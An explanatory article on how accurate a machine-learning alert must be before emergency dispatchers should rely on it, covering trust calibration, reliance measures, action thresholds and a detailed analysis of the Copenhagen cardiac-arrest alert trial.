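# How accurate a machine-learning model must be before emergency responders rely on it

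## Trust, reliance and what it means to calibrate them

A machine-learning model finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Emergency services and hospitals use such models to identify cardiac arrests, infections and floods, and the output normally goes to a person who decides what to do. Whether the model saves lives depends on how often it is right and whether that person acts on it when it is. Psychologists and engineers have studied when people act on a machine's advice for about forty years. Many of their terms are everyday words used in a narrower sense.

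An emergency dispatcher might take a call from a man who says his wife has collapsed and is making a snoring noise. An alert on the dispatcher's screen warns of a suspected cardiac arrest. The dispatcher has a few seconds to choose between telling him to start chest compressions and asking him more questions. If the alert is correct and the dispatcher keeps asking, the delay could kill his wife. If the alert is wrong and the dispatcher follows it, he will press hard on the chest of someone whose heart is beating, and an ambulance may go to her before a more urgent call.

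The dispatcher's *trust* is her attitude towards the system. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition later research still uses, describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The dispatcher is uncertain because she cannot see the patient's heart trace, and vulnerable because a wrong decision could harm the patient.

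*Reliance* is what a dispatcher does with an alert, regardless of how she feels about it. *Trustworthiness* is how capable the system is at the task. Some researchers divide reliance further. They use *compliance* for acting on an alert and keep "reliance" in a narrow sense for holding back because no alert has appeared. A dispatcher can comply with every alert and still not feel reassured when there isn't one. Most writing on AI uses "reliance" for both behaviors.

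### How trust and reliance come apart

Lee and See place trust in a sequence borrowed from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A dispatcher who believes that the system caught the last three cardiac arrests trusts it more and is inclined to follow its next alert. Whether she does also depends on her workload, her confidence in her own ability to recognise an arrest by listening, and the time she has. One of Lee and See's examples is an operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it but has no time to engage it. Similarly, a dispatcher who trusts the system may not act on an alert that appears while she is typing an address, because she never gets back to it.

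People may also rely on a system they don't trust. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice in 61 per cent of the final trials. These were laboratory tasks, very different from an emergency call, but a dispatcher might do the same because her protocol requires it, or because she thinks overriding an alert would be harder to explain afterwards than obeying it.

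In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that had measured both trust and reliance. They found that the average correlation between the two across people was "quite low". A manager who asks dispatchers how much they trust a new system therefore learns rather little about which of them will rely on it.

### Use, misuse and disuse

In 1997, the researchers Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for how people interact with automation. *Use* is a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it or to make bad decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of a system that could have helped. *Abuse* is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result.

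For a single call, the possibilities fit in a small table.

| | Dispatcher follows the system | Dispatcher rejects the system |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Appropriate reliance: compressions start early | Underreliance: the patient waits while questions continue |
| **System is wrong** | Overreliance: compressions on a beating heart, or a missed arrest | Appropriate rejection: her own judgement prevails |

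The absence of an alert counts as advice here. If the system misses a real cardiac arrest and the dispatcher is reassured because no alert appeared, she has relied on it too much. Researchers call this *automation bias*, a term that also covers favouring a system's output over contrary evidence. *Algorithm aversion* is one cause of underreliance, in which a dispatcher rejects a machine's advice but would have accepted advice that was no better from a colleague. A sensible assessment has to count both overreliance and underreliance, because a dispatcher who rejected all of the system's advice would never rely on it too much but would also reject advice that was correct.

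This vocabulary comes from control rooms, ships and cockpits. Lee and See cite operators who rejected automated controllers in paper mills, pilots who trusted an autopilot as it flew their Airbus A320 into the ground, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours before running aground. Through the 1980s and 1990s, researchers showed in the laboratory that they could measure operators' trust in automation consistently. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) traces the framework's spread from industrial automation to medical diagnosis, policing and investment, and most recently to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies of people taking advice from AI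 multiplied around 2020, and that most of them used models that predict a single label, such as "arrest" or "no arrest".

### What the dispatcher needs to know about an alert

Several numbers measure how often a system is right or wrong. Suppose a call centre takes 1,000 calls about people who have collapsed, and 20 of those people are in cardiac arrest. The *base rate*, how common the emergency is among the cases the system examines, is 2 per cent. The system flags 18 of the 20, so its *sensitivity*, the share of real emergencies it catches, is 90 per cent. It leaves 931 of the other 980 calls unflagged, so its *specificity*, the share of non-emergencies it correctly leaves unflagged, is 95 per cent. The remaining 49 calls produce false alerts.

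So the dispatchers see 67 alerts, of which 18 are real. The *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that turn out to be real emergencies, is 27 per cent. It is low because arrests are rare, not necessarily because the system is faulty. The 5 per cent of harmless calls that trigger an alert outnumber the 90 per cent of arrests that do. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were in arrest, the same detector would produce 180 true alerts and 40 false ones, and the positive predictive value would be 82 per cent. Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms, which designers often cause by ignoring the base rate when they decide how readily an alarm should sound.

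Overall accuracy is a poor guide. The system in the example judges 94.9 per cent of the 1,000 calls correctly, but a system that never raised an alert would score 98 per cent. The dispatcher needs to know how likely the system is to be right about the call she is handling. An alert has about a one in four chance of being real, while a blank screen is correct in 931 of 933 calls. The same system can therefore deserve much less confidence when it raises an alert than when it stays silent. Whether a one in four chance is enough to start compressions depends on the harm each kind of error would do. A separate question is the *failure tolerance* of everyone involved, which is how many errors, and of what kind, the dispatchers, the public and the authorities will accept before they stop relying on the system.

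### Two kinds of calibration

Some systems show a probability instead of a bare alert. *Model calibration* is the match between those probabilities and what happens. Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models*, write the condition as

P(Y = 1 | f(x) = α) = α, for every α between 0 and 1,

where f(x) is the model's score for call x and Y = 1 means that the patient is in arrest. In words: of all the calls that the model scores at 30 per cent, 30 per cent are arrests.

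*Trust calibration* is the match between a person's trust or reliance and the system's reliability in the case at hand. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. Trust above the line is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. They also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. *Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A dispatcher who trusts a mediocre system about as much as a superb one has poor resolution. *Specificity* is whether her trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. If the model does badly whenever a caller speaks through an interpreter, she needs to trust it less on those calls but not on others.

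A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. In the call centre above, a program that displayed "2 per cent" beside every call would satisfy the equation but help nobody. Vashistha and Farahi show this more generally with 400 simulated data sets of 15,000 cases each. They compared a calibrated model that was worse at separating the cases with a model that gave the wrong probabilities but ranked the cases correctly. The second model led to better decisions. They also prove that, wherever the best policy is to act above some threshold, a model that ranks cases correctly can achieve the highest possible expected benefit. They conclude that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be trustworthy.

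The proof assumes, however, that someone can choose the threshold. If a model halves every probability, an engineer can halve the alert threshold and get the same alerts. But a dispatcher who reads "20 per cent" and does not know to double it will hold back when she should act. Model calibration therefore matters more than the theorem implies when people read the probabilities themselves.

Even a well-calibrated model does not produce well-calibrated users. A plain alert hides the probability, so a call at 35 per cent and a call at 95 per cent look the same on the call-taker's screen. Where the probability is visible, its accuracy is an average over many calls and may not hold for the type of call she is handling. She also has information, such as a snoring noise on the line, that the model may lack or may already have counted. To combine her judgement with the model's, she must estimate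 how likely she is to be right. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which displaying the model's confidence for each case improved people's trust calibration but not their decisions.

### Measuring trust and reliance

Questionnaires measure trust by having people rate statements about a system on a scale. They capture people's attitudes but can be badly misleading about their behaviour. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. This is the opposite of what the scale's name suggests. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes earlier studies in which people's general propensity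 to trust failed to predict their reliance on AI.

Questionnaires also tend to measure trust in the system as a whole, whereas calibration concerns particular cases. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the United Kingdom judge 15 AI assessments of skin lesions one by one, and compared their ratings with how well the system had performed on the cases each person saw. Participants hardly distinguished between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, so the three questions may measure a single impression. Participants' calibration also did not steadily improve over the 15 cases.

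Pooling participants from different conditions can also give a misleading picture of how trust relates to reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI support, reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the system's recommendations across all participants. Within each of the three conditions for which it gives figures, the correlation is negative, between −0.17 and −0.35. Differences between the groups could produce this reversal, but the figures for two of the conditions are identical, and it would be wise to replicate the result before building on it.

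The alternative is to observe what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance this way. Eight recorded the *agreement fraction*, the share of decisions that match the AI's advice, and eight the *switch fraction*, the share in which people changed their first answer after seeing the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that agreement cannot separate reliance from coincidence. If the dispatcher and the system would independently reach the same judgement on 90 calls out of 100, her agreement fraction would be 90 per cent even if she never looked at the system's advice.

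Counting how often dispatchers switch to the system's answer excludes coincidental agreement, but has a worse problem in that it doesn't separate switches that correct an error from switches that introduce one. Suppose two dispatchers each initially disagree with the system on 10 of 100 calls, and the system is right on six of the 10 and the dispatcher on four. The first dispatcher switches on three of the six and one of the four. The second switches on none of the six and all of the four. Both have changed four decisions and now agree with the system on 94 calls, but the first makes two fewer errors than before and the second makes four more.

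To tell these two apart, about half of the experiments in the review use two measures introduced in 2023. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the system's advice when they were initially wrong and the advice is correct. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their own answer when they were initially right and the advice is wrong. The dispatcher with some discernment scores 50 per cent on the first measure and 75 per cent on the second, while her colleague scores zero on both. For numerical judgements, researchers use the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the gap between it and their first estimate. A dispatcher who thinks an arrest 20 per cent likely, sees 80 per cent on the screen and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of one half. This measures how much the advice influenced her, but not whether it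 improved her judgement.

All the measures of switching need a first answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments obtained one by making participants decide before they saw the advice. Dispatchers, however, receive the alert while they are still deciding. Deciding first may also change how much people rely on the advice, since earlier research that Ventura and colleagues review found that people over-rely on AI less often when they must first commit to an answer. The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were lay people or crowd workers, and seven experiments used a simulated system. Raees and Papangelis doubt that such results apply to people doing their own jobs.

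Records from real use avoid the artificial setting but don't capture the person's reasoning. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, notes that the logs preserve what users type next but mostly don't show their beliefs or later decisions. Similarly, a dispatch log contains the alert and the time at which compressions began, but not whether the alert led to the compressions. Reliance is even harder to measure when the model's output is written text. A dispatcher who uses half of a paragraph summarising the call has neither followed nor rejected it, so Ibrahim and colleagues want researchers to track how much of a text people keep and what results from it.

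Henrique and Santos measure calibration by results. They take the total reward that the best possible decisions would have earned over a series of cases and subtract the reward that the human and the AI together actually earned. If each correct decision counts as 1, a dispatcher who gets 92 calls out of 100 right is 8 away from perfect calibration. They acknowledge that this measure uses behaviour as a proxy for trust and can be computed only once the outcomes are known.

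Trust calibration also requires a correct decision to compare with. Benk and Sokol criticise it for this assumption, and object that researchers have applied it to problems where the goals and options are unsettled or the right answer is unknowable. The objection mostly does not apply to the dispatcher, because the patient either was or was not in cardiac arrest and a hospital can usually establish which. It applies more strongly to an official who must decide whether to evacuate a town. If the storm turns away, the official can check the forecast against the weather, but no record will show whether the town should have been evacuated.

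## The Copenhagen emergency-call trial

Copenhagen's emergency medical service has tested an alert much like the one in the dispatcher's example. The model behind it identified more cardiac arrests than the service's dispatchers did. Researchers then showed dispatchers the alerts on a random half of the calls the model had flagged. The dispatchers recognised barely more arrests on those calls than on the other half, and no faster. Much of the reason is that the alerts could have revealed few additional arrests, though distrust of the machine may also have contributed.

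### The recorded calls

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, first tested the model on recordings. They used 108,607 calls the service answered in 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest that a dispatcher could have recognised. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training in emergency calls. The Danish company Corti supplied the model, trained it on some of the recordings and tested it only on others.

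The model recognised 84.1 per cent of the cardiac arrests, compared with 72.5 per cent for the dispatchers. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, and theirs was 54. On calls where both recognised the arrest, the model was 26 seconds faster on average. This gap is larger than the difference between the medians because the dispatcher took far longer than the model on some calls.

The model and the dispatchers both recognised 655 of the 918 cardiac arrests. The model alone recognised another 117, the dispatchers alone recognised 10, and neither recognised the remaining 136. In the 117 calls that only the model recognised, the caller was more often unable to reach the patient, and the dispatcher had less often asked whether the patient was conscious.

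In the test on recorded calls, the model classified each call only at the end of the recording, too late to help, and about four in five of its alerts were false. Blomberg and colleagues did not consider the false alerts a critical failure, because a dispatcher could respond to an alert by asking again about breathing and consciousness. They called for a randomised trial, ideally one that measured survival.

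### How the alert worked

The trial used the same model without retraining it. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), an ethical assessment that two of the trial's researchers helped to write, describes how it works. One program converts the conversation to text. Every second, a second program uses all the text so far to estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest. An alert appears once the probability passes a fixed threshold. If the caller says the patient is unconscious, the probability rises, and if the caller then mentions blue lips, it rises enough to trigger the alert.

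The model used only the words spoken on the call. An earlier version also used background sound, because some patients in cardiac arrest gasp in a way that callers mistake for normal breathing. Passing buses and scraping chairs sounded similar to these gasps, so the developers made the model disregard background noise. It would therefore miss a snoring noise like the one in the earlier example unless the caller mentioned it, although the dispatcher could still hear it. The speech recognition covered only Danish, and the model missed more arrests when callers spoke another language or a heavy dialect.

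The alert was a conspicuous message on the dispatcher's main screen. It read "Suspect cardiac arrest", according to the registry entry in MedPath's *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*, and gave no reason. Accounts differ slightly on what dispatchers were supposed to do next. Zicari and colleagues report that dispatchers were instructed to repeat their questions about consciousness and breathing. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), the trial's own publication, describes a choice between ignoring the alert and immediately sending an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician. The two accounts are consistent if dispatchers asked the questions first, but in that case the procedure included some delay after each alert.

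### The design

The service received 226,130 calls between 1 September 2018 and 31 December 2019, and the model processed 169,049 of them. It was down for the other quarter because the servers were too small for the load. Blomberg and colleagues report that the downtime fell evenly across the day and across dispatchers, so it should not have biased the comparison. They had to prolong the trial to make up for it.

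The model flagged 5,847 calls, of which 5,242 were eligible. A random-number program assigned 2,581 to a group in which the dispatcher saw the alert and 2,661 to a group in which the system recorded the alert but hid it. The same dispatchers took calls in both groups. When no alert appeared, they could not tell whether the model had flagged nothing, was not running, or had raised a hidden alert.

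The researchers then checked each call against the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry and excluded 4,588, of which 4,283 were false alerts. The others included repeat calls about the same patient and calls in which someone had already begun resuscitation. That left 654 confirmed arrests, 318 with a visible alert and 336 with a hidden one. Excluding so many calls after randomisation does little harm here, unlike in most trials, because whether a patient's heart had stopped did not depend on what the dispatcher saw.

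The researchers registered the trial in August 2019, nearly a year after it began. Late registration lets researchers pick whichever outcome looks best, though that is less of a worry when the main result is unfavourable.

### What the dispatchers did

Dispatchers recognised 296 of the 318 arrests with a visible alert (93.1 per cent) and 304 of the 336 without one (90.5 per cent). The P value was .15, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 15 times in 100 if the alerts had no effect. A table in the publication gives 93.7 per cent for the alert group, but the counts work out to 93.1.

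Dispatchers who saw the alerts were also no quicker to recognise cardiac arrest. In both groups, dispatchers recognised it about 1.7 minutes into the call on average. They did so 20 seconds after a visible alert appeared and 22 seconds after a hidden one would have appeared. They began giving instructions for chest compressions in 64.8 per cent of the calls with alerts and 61.9 per cent of those without, another difference that chance could easily explain.

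Agreement is a poor measure of reliance because dispatchers can reach the same conclusion as the model without seeing its alert. They agreed with 93 per cent of the alerts they saw, but their own judgements also matched 90 per cent of the alerts they never saw.

The model performed almost exactly as it had on the recordings when it was used on live calls. The figures for the trial period cover all 169,049 processed calls, including 1,110 cardiac arrests.

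| | Model, 2014 | Dispatchers, 2014 | Model, trial period | Dispatchers, trial period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | 84.1% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| **Specificity** | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 20.9% | 33.0% | 17.8% | 55.8% |

So the usual explanation for a disappointing trial, that the model did worse outside the laboratory, does not apply.

### How much the alerts could have added

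The dispatchers' recognition rate for cardiac arrests is higher in the trial (90.5 per cent) than in the table (77.5 per cent) because the trial included only calls that the model had flagged. The figure in the table also covers the arrests that the model missed, most of which the dispatchers missed too.

Without alerts, dispatchers already recognised 90.5 per cent of the arrests that the model flagged, so even perfect compliance could have added only 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of 10 points, the approximate gap between the model and the dispatchers across all arrests in the recordings. Among the arrests that the model had flagged in 2014, dispatchers had recognised 85 per cent, which would have left 15 points to gain.

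The trial included 654 arrests, fewer than the planned 712. Even if the alerts had halved the number of arrests that dispatchers missed, a trial of this size would have had about a one in three chance of finding no significant difference, by a standard calculation. The counts give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the share of arrests recognised that runs from a loss of about 1.6 percentage points to a gain of about 6.8. Dispatchers missed 22 arrests in the alert group, compared with the roughly 30 they would have missed at the other group's rate. The difference of about eight patients may be due to the alerts or to chance.

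The comparison could also understate the effect of the alerts. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that dispatchers may have learnt from the alerts and become better at recognising arrests on calls without them, which would narrow the gap between the groups.

The same alerts would have more room to improve recognition in a call centre where dispatchers miss more cardiac arrests. *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle* cites studies in which dispatchers recognised between 46 and 98 per cent of cardiac arrests.

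Dispatchers had little room to improve at recognition, but they could have become faster, since the model was ahead of them by about 20 seconds on average. That time matters because a patient's chance of survival falls by roughly 10 per cent with each minute without resuscitation. Dispatchers were nonetheless no faster with the alerts, which is better evidence than the recognition result that the alerts changed little.

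### Why the alerts changed so little

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers apparently did not comply with the alerts, and write that in hindsight they should have given the dispatchers more education. They had introduced the system at four staff meetings, each with an hour of training, followed by a pilot month in which every alert was visible. This is little preparation for a tool meant to change a decision made in seconds. But because every dispatcher had access to the same preparation, the trial cannot show what more training would have done.

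Distrust is a plausible explanation for the dispatchers' behavior, but nobody measured it. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that no empirical study has investigated why they behaved as they did. Zicari and colleagues list several possible reasons without testing them. Dispatchers may have seen the system as a way to expose their mistakes, or may not have paid attention to an alert that made no sound. They had also helped to design the alert, and may have preferred a version that put little pressure on them.

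False alerts are a more plausible explanation, since 82 per cent of the alerts that dispatchers saw were wrong. Following every alert would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7 per cent, and a dispatcher who has followed several false alerts has some reason to discount the next. This is usually called alert fatigue, but the dispatchers saw few alerts. The service had about 65 dispatchers, so each saw roughly 40 alerts in 16 months, or two or three a month, and only about seven of the 40 were real. The problem may have been less fatigue than having few chances to learn when an alert was worth following.

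The trial's design made this learning harder. The model ran on three-quarters of the calls and flagged 85 per cent of the cardiac arrests among them, but the system hid about half of the alerts. A dispatcher would therefore have seen an alert in only about a third of all cardiac arrests.

The alert gave no reasons, which would have made matters worse. A dispatcher could not tell whether an alert came from a clear description of a lifeless patient or from a misheard word. Hildt thinks this could have played an essential role in the dispatchers' hesitancy. The argument is reasonable, but the trial could not test it because no group saw alerts with reasons.

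Another possible explanation, which does not involve reluctance, is that dispatchers were already doing what the alerts suggested. The model relied only on the conversation, which the dispatcher was leading. By the time the caller had said enough to trigger an alert, a competent dispatcher may already have been asking the deciding question. If the alert then prompted her to ask about breathing, she would carry on as before, and the log would look the same as if she had ignored it.

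The trial can measure the effect of showing dispatchers an alert rather than hiding it, and it shows that there was little room for recognition to improve. Distrust, false alerts, alerts without reasons and too little training all remain possible explanations, alone or together, because none of them differed between the two groups. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary them one at a time, for instance by giving half of the dispatchers alerts that include reasons or alerts with a higher threshold.

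### Later studies

The service put the model into regular use in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial appeared in print. It is not known whether the model has saved anyone. The researchers told Zicari and colleagues that measuring patient outcomes would have required several centres or about eight years.

Models have also outperformed dispatchers in later comparisons. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025) describes an observational study of 851 cardiac-arrest calls in which a model identified 36 per cent of the arrests within the first minute, compared with 25 per cent for dispatchers. The model was 28 seconds faster on average. The Copenhagen recordings had already produced this kind of result for detection, but the trial's difficulty arose after detection. ChatCPR, a language-model system, has the different task of coaching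 callers through resuscitation. Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* reports that it outperformed human dispatchers in every comparison on completed real calls, particularly in assessing the patient and explaining how deep and how fast to press.

As of mid-2024, the Copenhagen trial was apparently still the only randomised trial in the field, and reviewers describe it differently. Puticiu and colleagues say it validated real-time support, and give the 93.1 and 90.5 per cent figures without mentioning that the difference was not significant. *Cardiac Arrest*, another 2025 review, correctly reports that the same figures show no significant improvement.

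Two projects could supply the missing evidence. One is in the Australian state of Victoria, where a team developed its own alert for call-takers, who had historically missed more than 20 per cent of cardiac arrests. Safer Care Victoria's *Artificial intelligence in cardiac arrest* reported encouraging early results in August 2021 but gave no figures. Final results were expected in March 2022. The Heart Foundation describes a randomised trial of the tool.

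A Canadian team has funding to test a model in several call centres, which will alternate between periods with and without it. The Ottawa Hospital's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?* says the screen will show how likely a cardiac arrest is and why, which the Copenhagen alert did not. The team also plans to record whether call-takers trust and use the system, and whether more patients survive. The lead investigator says early testing suggests that survival could improve by about five per cent, or 2,000 lives a year across Canada. This projection will hold only if call-takers act on what the screen shows.

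## How accurate a model must be before following it helps

A dispatcher can be right to ignore an alert. More than four in five of the Copenhagen alerts were false, and a dispatcher who follows a false alert may send away an ambulance that someone else needs. Whether she should follow an alert depends on how likely it is to be real, and on how much harm is done by following a false alert or ignoring a real one. We can use these to calculate how accurate a model has to be. The calculation assumes that people use the model's advice well, but in experiments they often don't.

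### When an alert is worth acting on

Let *p* be the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest, given everything the dispatcher knows, including the alert. If she responds to a real arrest, the gain is *B*, the net benefit of a needed response. If she responds and there is no arrest, the loss is *C*, the cost of a needless response. Responding therefore gains *pB* on average and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, and it is worthwhile when

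*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

The fraction on the right is the *action threshold*. If a needed response does as much good as a needless one does harm, the threshold is 50 per cent. If the good is four times the harm, the threshold is 20 per cent, and if it is 99 times the harm, the threshold is 1 per cent. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, developed the rule for doctors who must treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when its probability is low, because it can kill quickly. They want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

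The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from someone's threshold for acting how they weigh a missed case against an unnecessary intervention. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20 per cent. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

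*B* is a net figure because a response does some harm even when the patient needs it. An ambulance sent to a real arrest is as unavailable to other patients as one sent to a false alarm. Suppose its absence does those patients one unit of harm, and reaching a real arrest gives the patient 30 units of benefit. Then *B* is 29, *C* is 1 and the threshold is one in 30, or 3.3 per cent. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) shows that the threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. The threshold would double if the response prevented half as many deaths and did the same harm, or if the person deciding gave that harm twice the weight.

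The calculation assumes that *B* is the same whatever the probability of an arrest, which may be wrong for emergency calls. In the 2014 recordings from Copenhagen, callers were more often unable to reach the patient in the arrests that only the model recognised. A caller who cannot reach the patient cannot start chest compressions, so *B* may be smallest for these additional arrests.

The rule also assumes that the dispatcher must decide at once. Pauker and Kassirer calculated two thresholds for a doctor who can order a test first. The doctor should do nothing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat if it is above the upper one, and test if it is in between. A dispatcher can test by asking again whether the patient is breathing. This takes a few seconds, so an alert can justify it even when the chance of an arrest is small. Sending a physician's vehicle uses far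 more resources and needs a higher probability.

### From a model's accuracy to the value of its alerts

The probability to compare with the threshold is the positive predictive value, which follows from the sensitivity (Se), the specificity (Sp) and the base rate (π):

PPV = (Se × π) / (Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)).

The share of alerts that are real is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, true and false. During the Copenhagen trial, the model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a cardiac arrest, a base rate of 0.66 per cent. With a sensitivity of 85.0 per cent, it caught about 944 of those arrests. With a specificity of 97.4 per cent, it wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of the other 167,939 calls, or about 4,366. About 17.8 per cent of the roughly 5,310 alerts were therefore real. The published number of flagged calls is 5,847, about a tenth more than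 these rates imply, so the counts calculated here are approximate.

When dispatchers concluded that a patient was in cardiac arrest, they were right 55.8 per cent of the time. To match that rate without missing any more arrests, the model could raise only about 747 false alerts, which requires a specificity of about 99.6 per cent. Its specificity was 97.4 per cent, so it would have to eliminate five of every six false alerts. Even if the model caught every arrest, its positive predictive value would rise only to 20 per cent if its specificity stayed the same. Blomberg and colleagues therefore recommended work on the model's specificity.

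A model does not have to match the dispatchers to be useful, however. Its alerts only have to be real more often than the action threshold requires. Combining the two formulas gives the condition

Se × π × *B* > (1 − Sp) × (1 − π) × *C*.

The table applies this to a model with the Copenhagen sensitivity and base rate. Its figures are calculated using hypothetical values of *B*.

| Benefit of a needed response compared with the cost of a needless one | Action threshold | Lowest specificity at which following every alert helps |
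|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 99.4% |
| 4 times | 20% | 97.8% |
| 10 times | 9.1% | 94.4% |
| 50 times | 2.0% | 71.9% |

The Copenhagen model meets the standard in the last two rows and fails it in the first two. Following it does as much good as harm when the benefit of finding one cardiac arrest is about 4.6 times the harm of one needless response. Blomberg and colleagues did not estimate *B* and *C*, so we can't tell from their data which row applies to Copenhagen.

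### Where the model and the dispatcher disagree

The table treats each alert as if no help would be sent without it. But a dispatcher also listens to the caller and may recognise the arrest herself. If she would have sent help anyway, the alert can at most save some time. It can change whether a patient gets help only on calls where she would have decided differently without it.

Blomberg and colleagues found that if the dispatchers had heeded every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests, but they would also have sent a full cardiac-arrest response to 1,519 more patients who were not in arrest. The other 2,764 false alerts would have required no extra ambulances, because the dispatchers had already sent a full response to those calls.

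Dividing 1,519 by 54 gives about 28 extra responses for each arrest gained. In the 1,573 cases where an alert would have changed what the dispatcher did, it was right 54 times, or about 3 per cent. Both figures are approximate and calculated from the published counts.

Of the 54 arrests that dispatchers missed, 22 were in the group that saw the alerts and 32 were in the group that did not. Only those 22 can be cases in which a dispatcher saw an alert and doubted it. If the 1,519 extra responses divide between the groups in the same proportion as the false alerts, 22 of about 775 doubted alerts were right, which is again about 3 per cent.

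The 54 arrests that dispatchers failed to recognise don't include any among the roughly 300 calls that the researchers excluded after randomisation for reasons other than a false alert. They also aren't directly comparable with the 1,519 calls, which are those to which dispatchers sent less than a full response. Dispatchers may have sent a full response to some of the 54 patients for another reason, and an alert would have helped those patients less.

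But the ratio leaves out the 20 seconds or so that dispatchers could have saved on the other arrests by acting on each alert as it appeared.

These figures are rough, but the difference between 4.6 and 28 false alerts per real arrest is large enough to change what a responder should do. Suppose finding an arrest is worth ten needless responses, so a response is justified when the chance of an arrest is above 9.1 per cent. Someone with no ability to recognise an arrest should follow every alert, because 17.8 per cent of them are real. A Copenhagen dispatcher should not send a full response based solely on an alert that contradicts her own judgement, because only about 3 per cent of those are real. The better dispatchers already are at recognising arrests, the more accurate a model must be before they should follow it over their own judgement.

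Whether 28 extra responses is too many depends on the service. One with spare ambulances might accept them more readily than one whose ambulances are all busy. Recognising an arrest also doesn't always save the patient. If recognition raised a patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, a figure chosen only for illustration, the service would send about 280 extra responses for each life saved.

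### The 0.70 crossover

Another approach is to measure how well people perform with aids of varying quality and find the point at which an aid begins to help. In a 2007 review, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 data points from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids. They found that people gained more from an aid the higher its reliability, meaning the share of its judgements that are correct. When reliability was below about 0.70, people did worse than with no aid.

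An aid that is right two-thirds of the time causes losses because people rely on it when they could ignore it. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, cite the review as evidence that people may keep depending on a poor aid even when they would do better without it. They put the crossover at around 0.75, which suggests that the figure is only approximate.

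A reliability score above 0.70 is not enough to justify approving a model. The Copenhagen model classified about 97.3 per cent of calls correctly, but only one call in 152 concerned a cardiac arrest, and most of the model's alerts were false. Reliability is more informative in the laboratory, where experimenters usually make the event common. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, student pilots watched for aircraft on a collision course, and 46 of every 80 aircraft were on one.

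Reliability also gives misses and false alerts the same weight. Wickens and Colcombe tested two alerting systems that were each right about 60 of 80 aircraft, a reliability of 0.75. One made ten misses and ten false alerts, and the other made four misses and 16 false alerts. Pilots detected conflicts more accurately and flew better with the second system. The systems were tested in separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed, but the two would score the same under a standard based on reliability alone.

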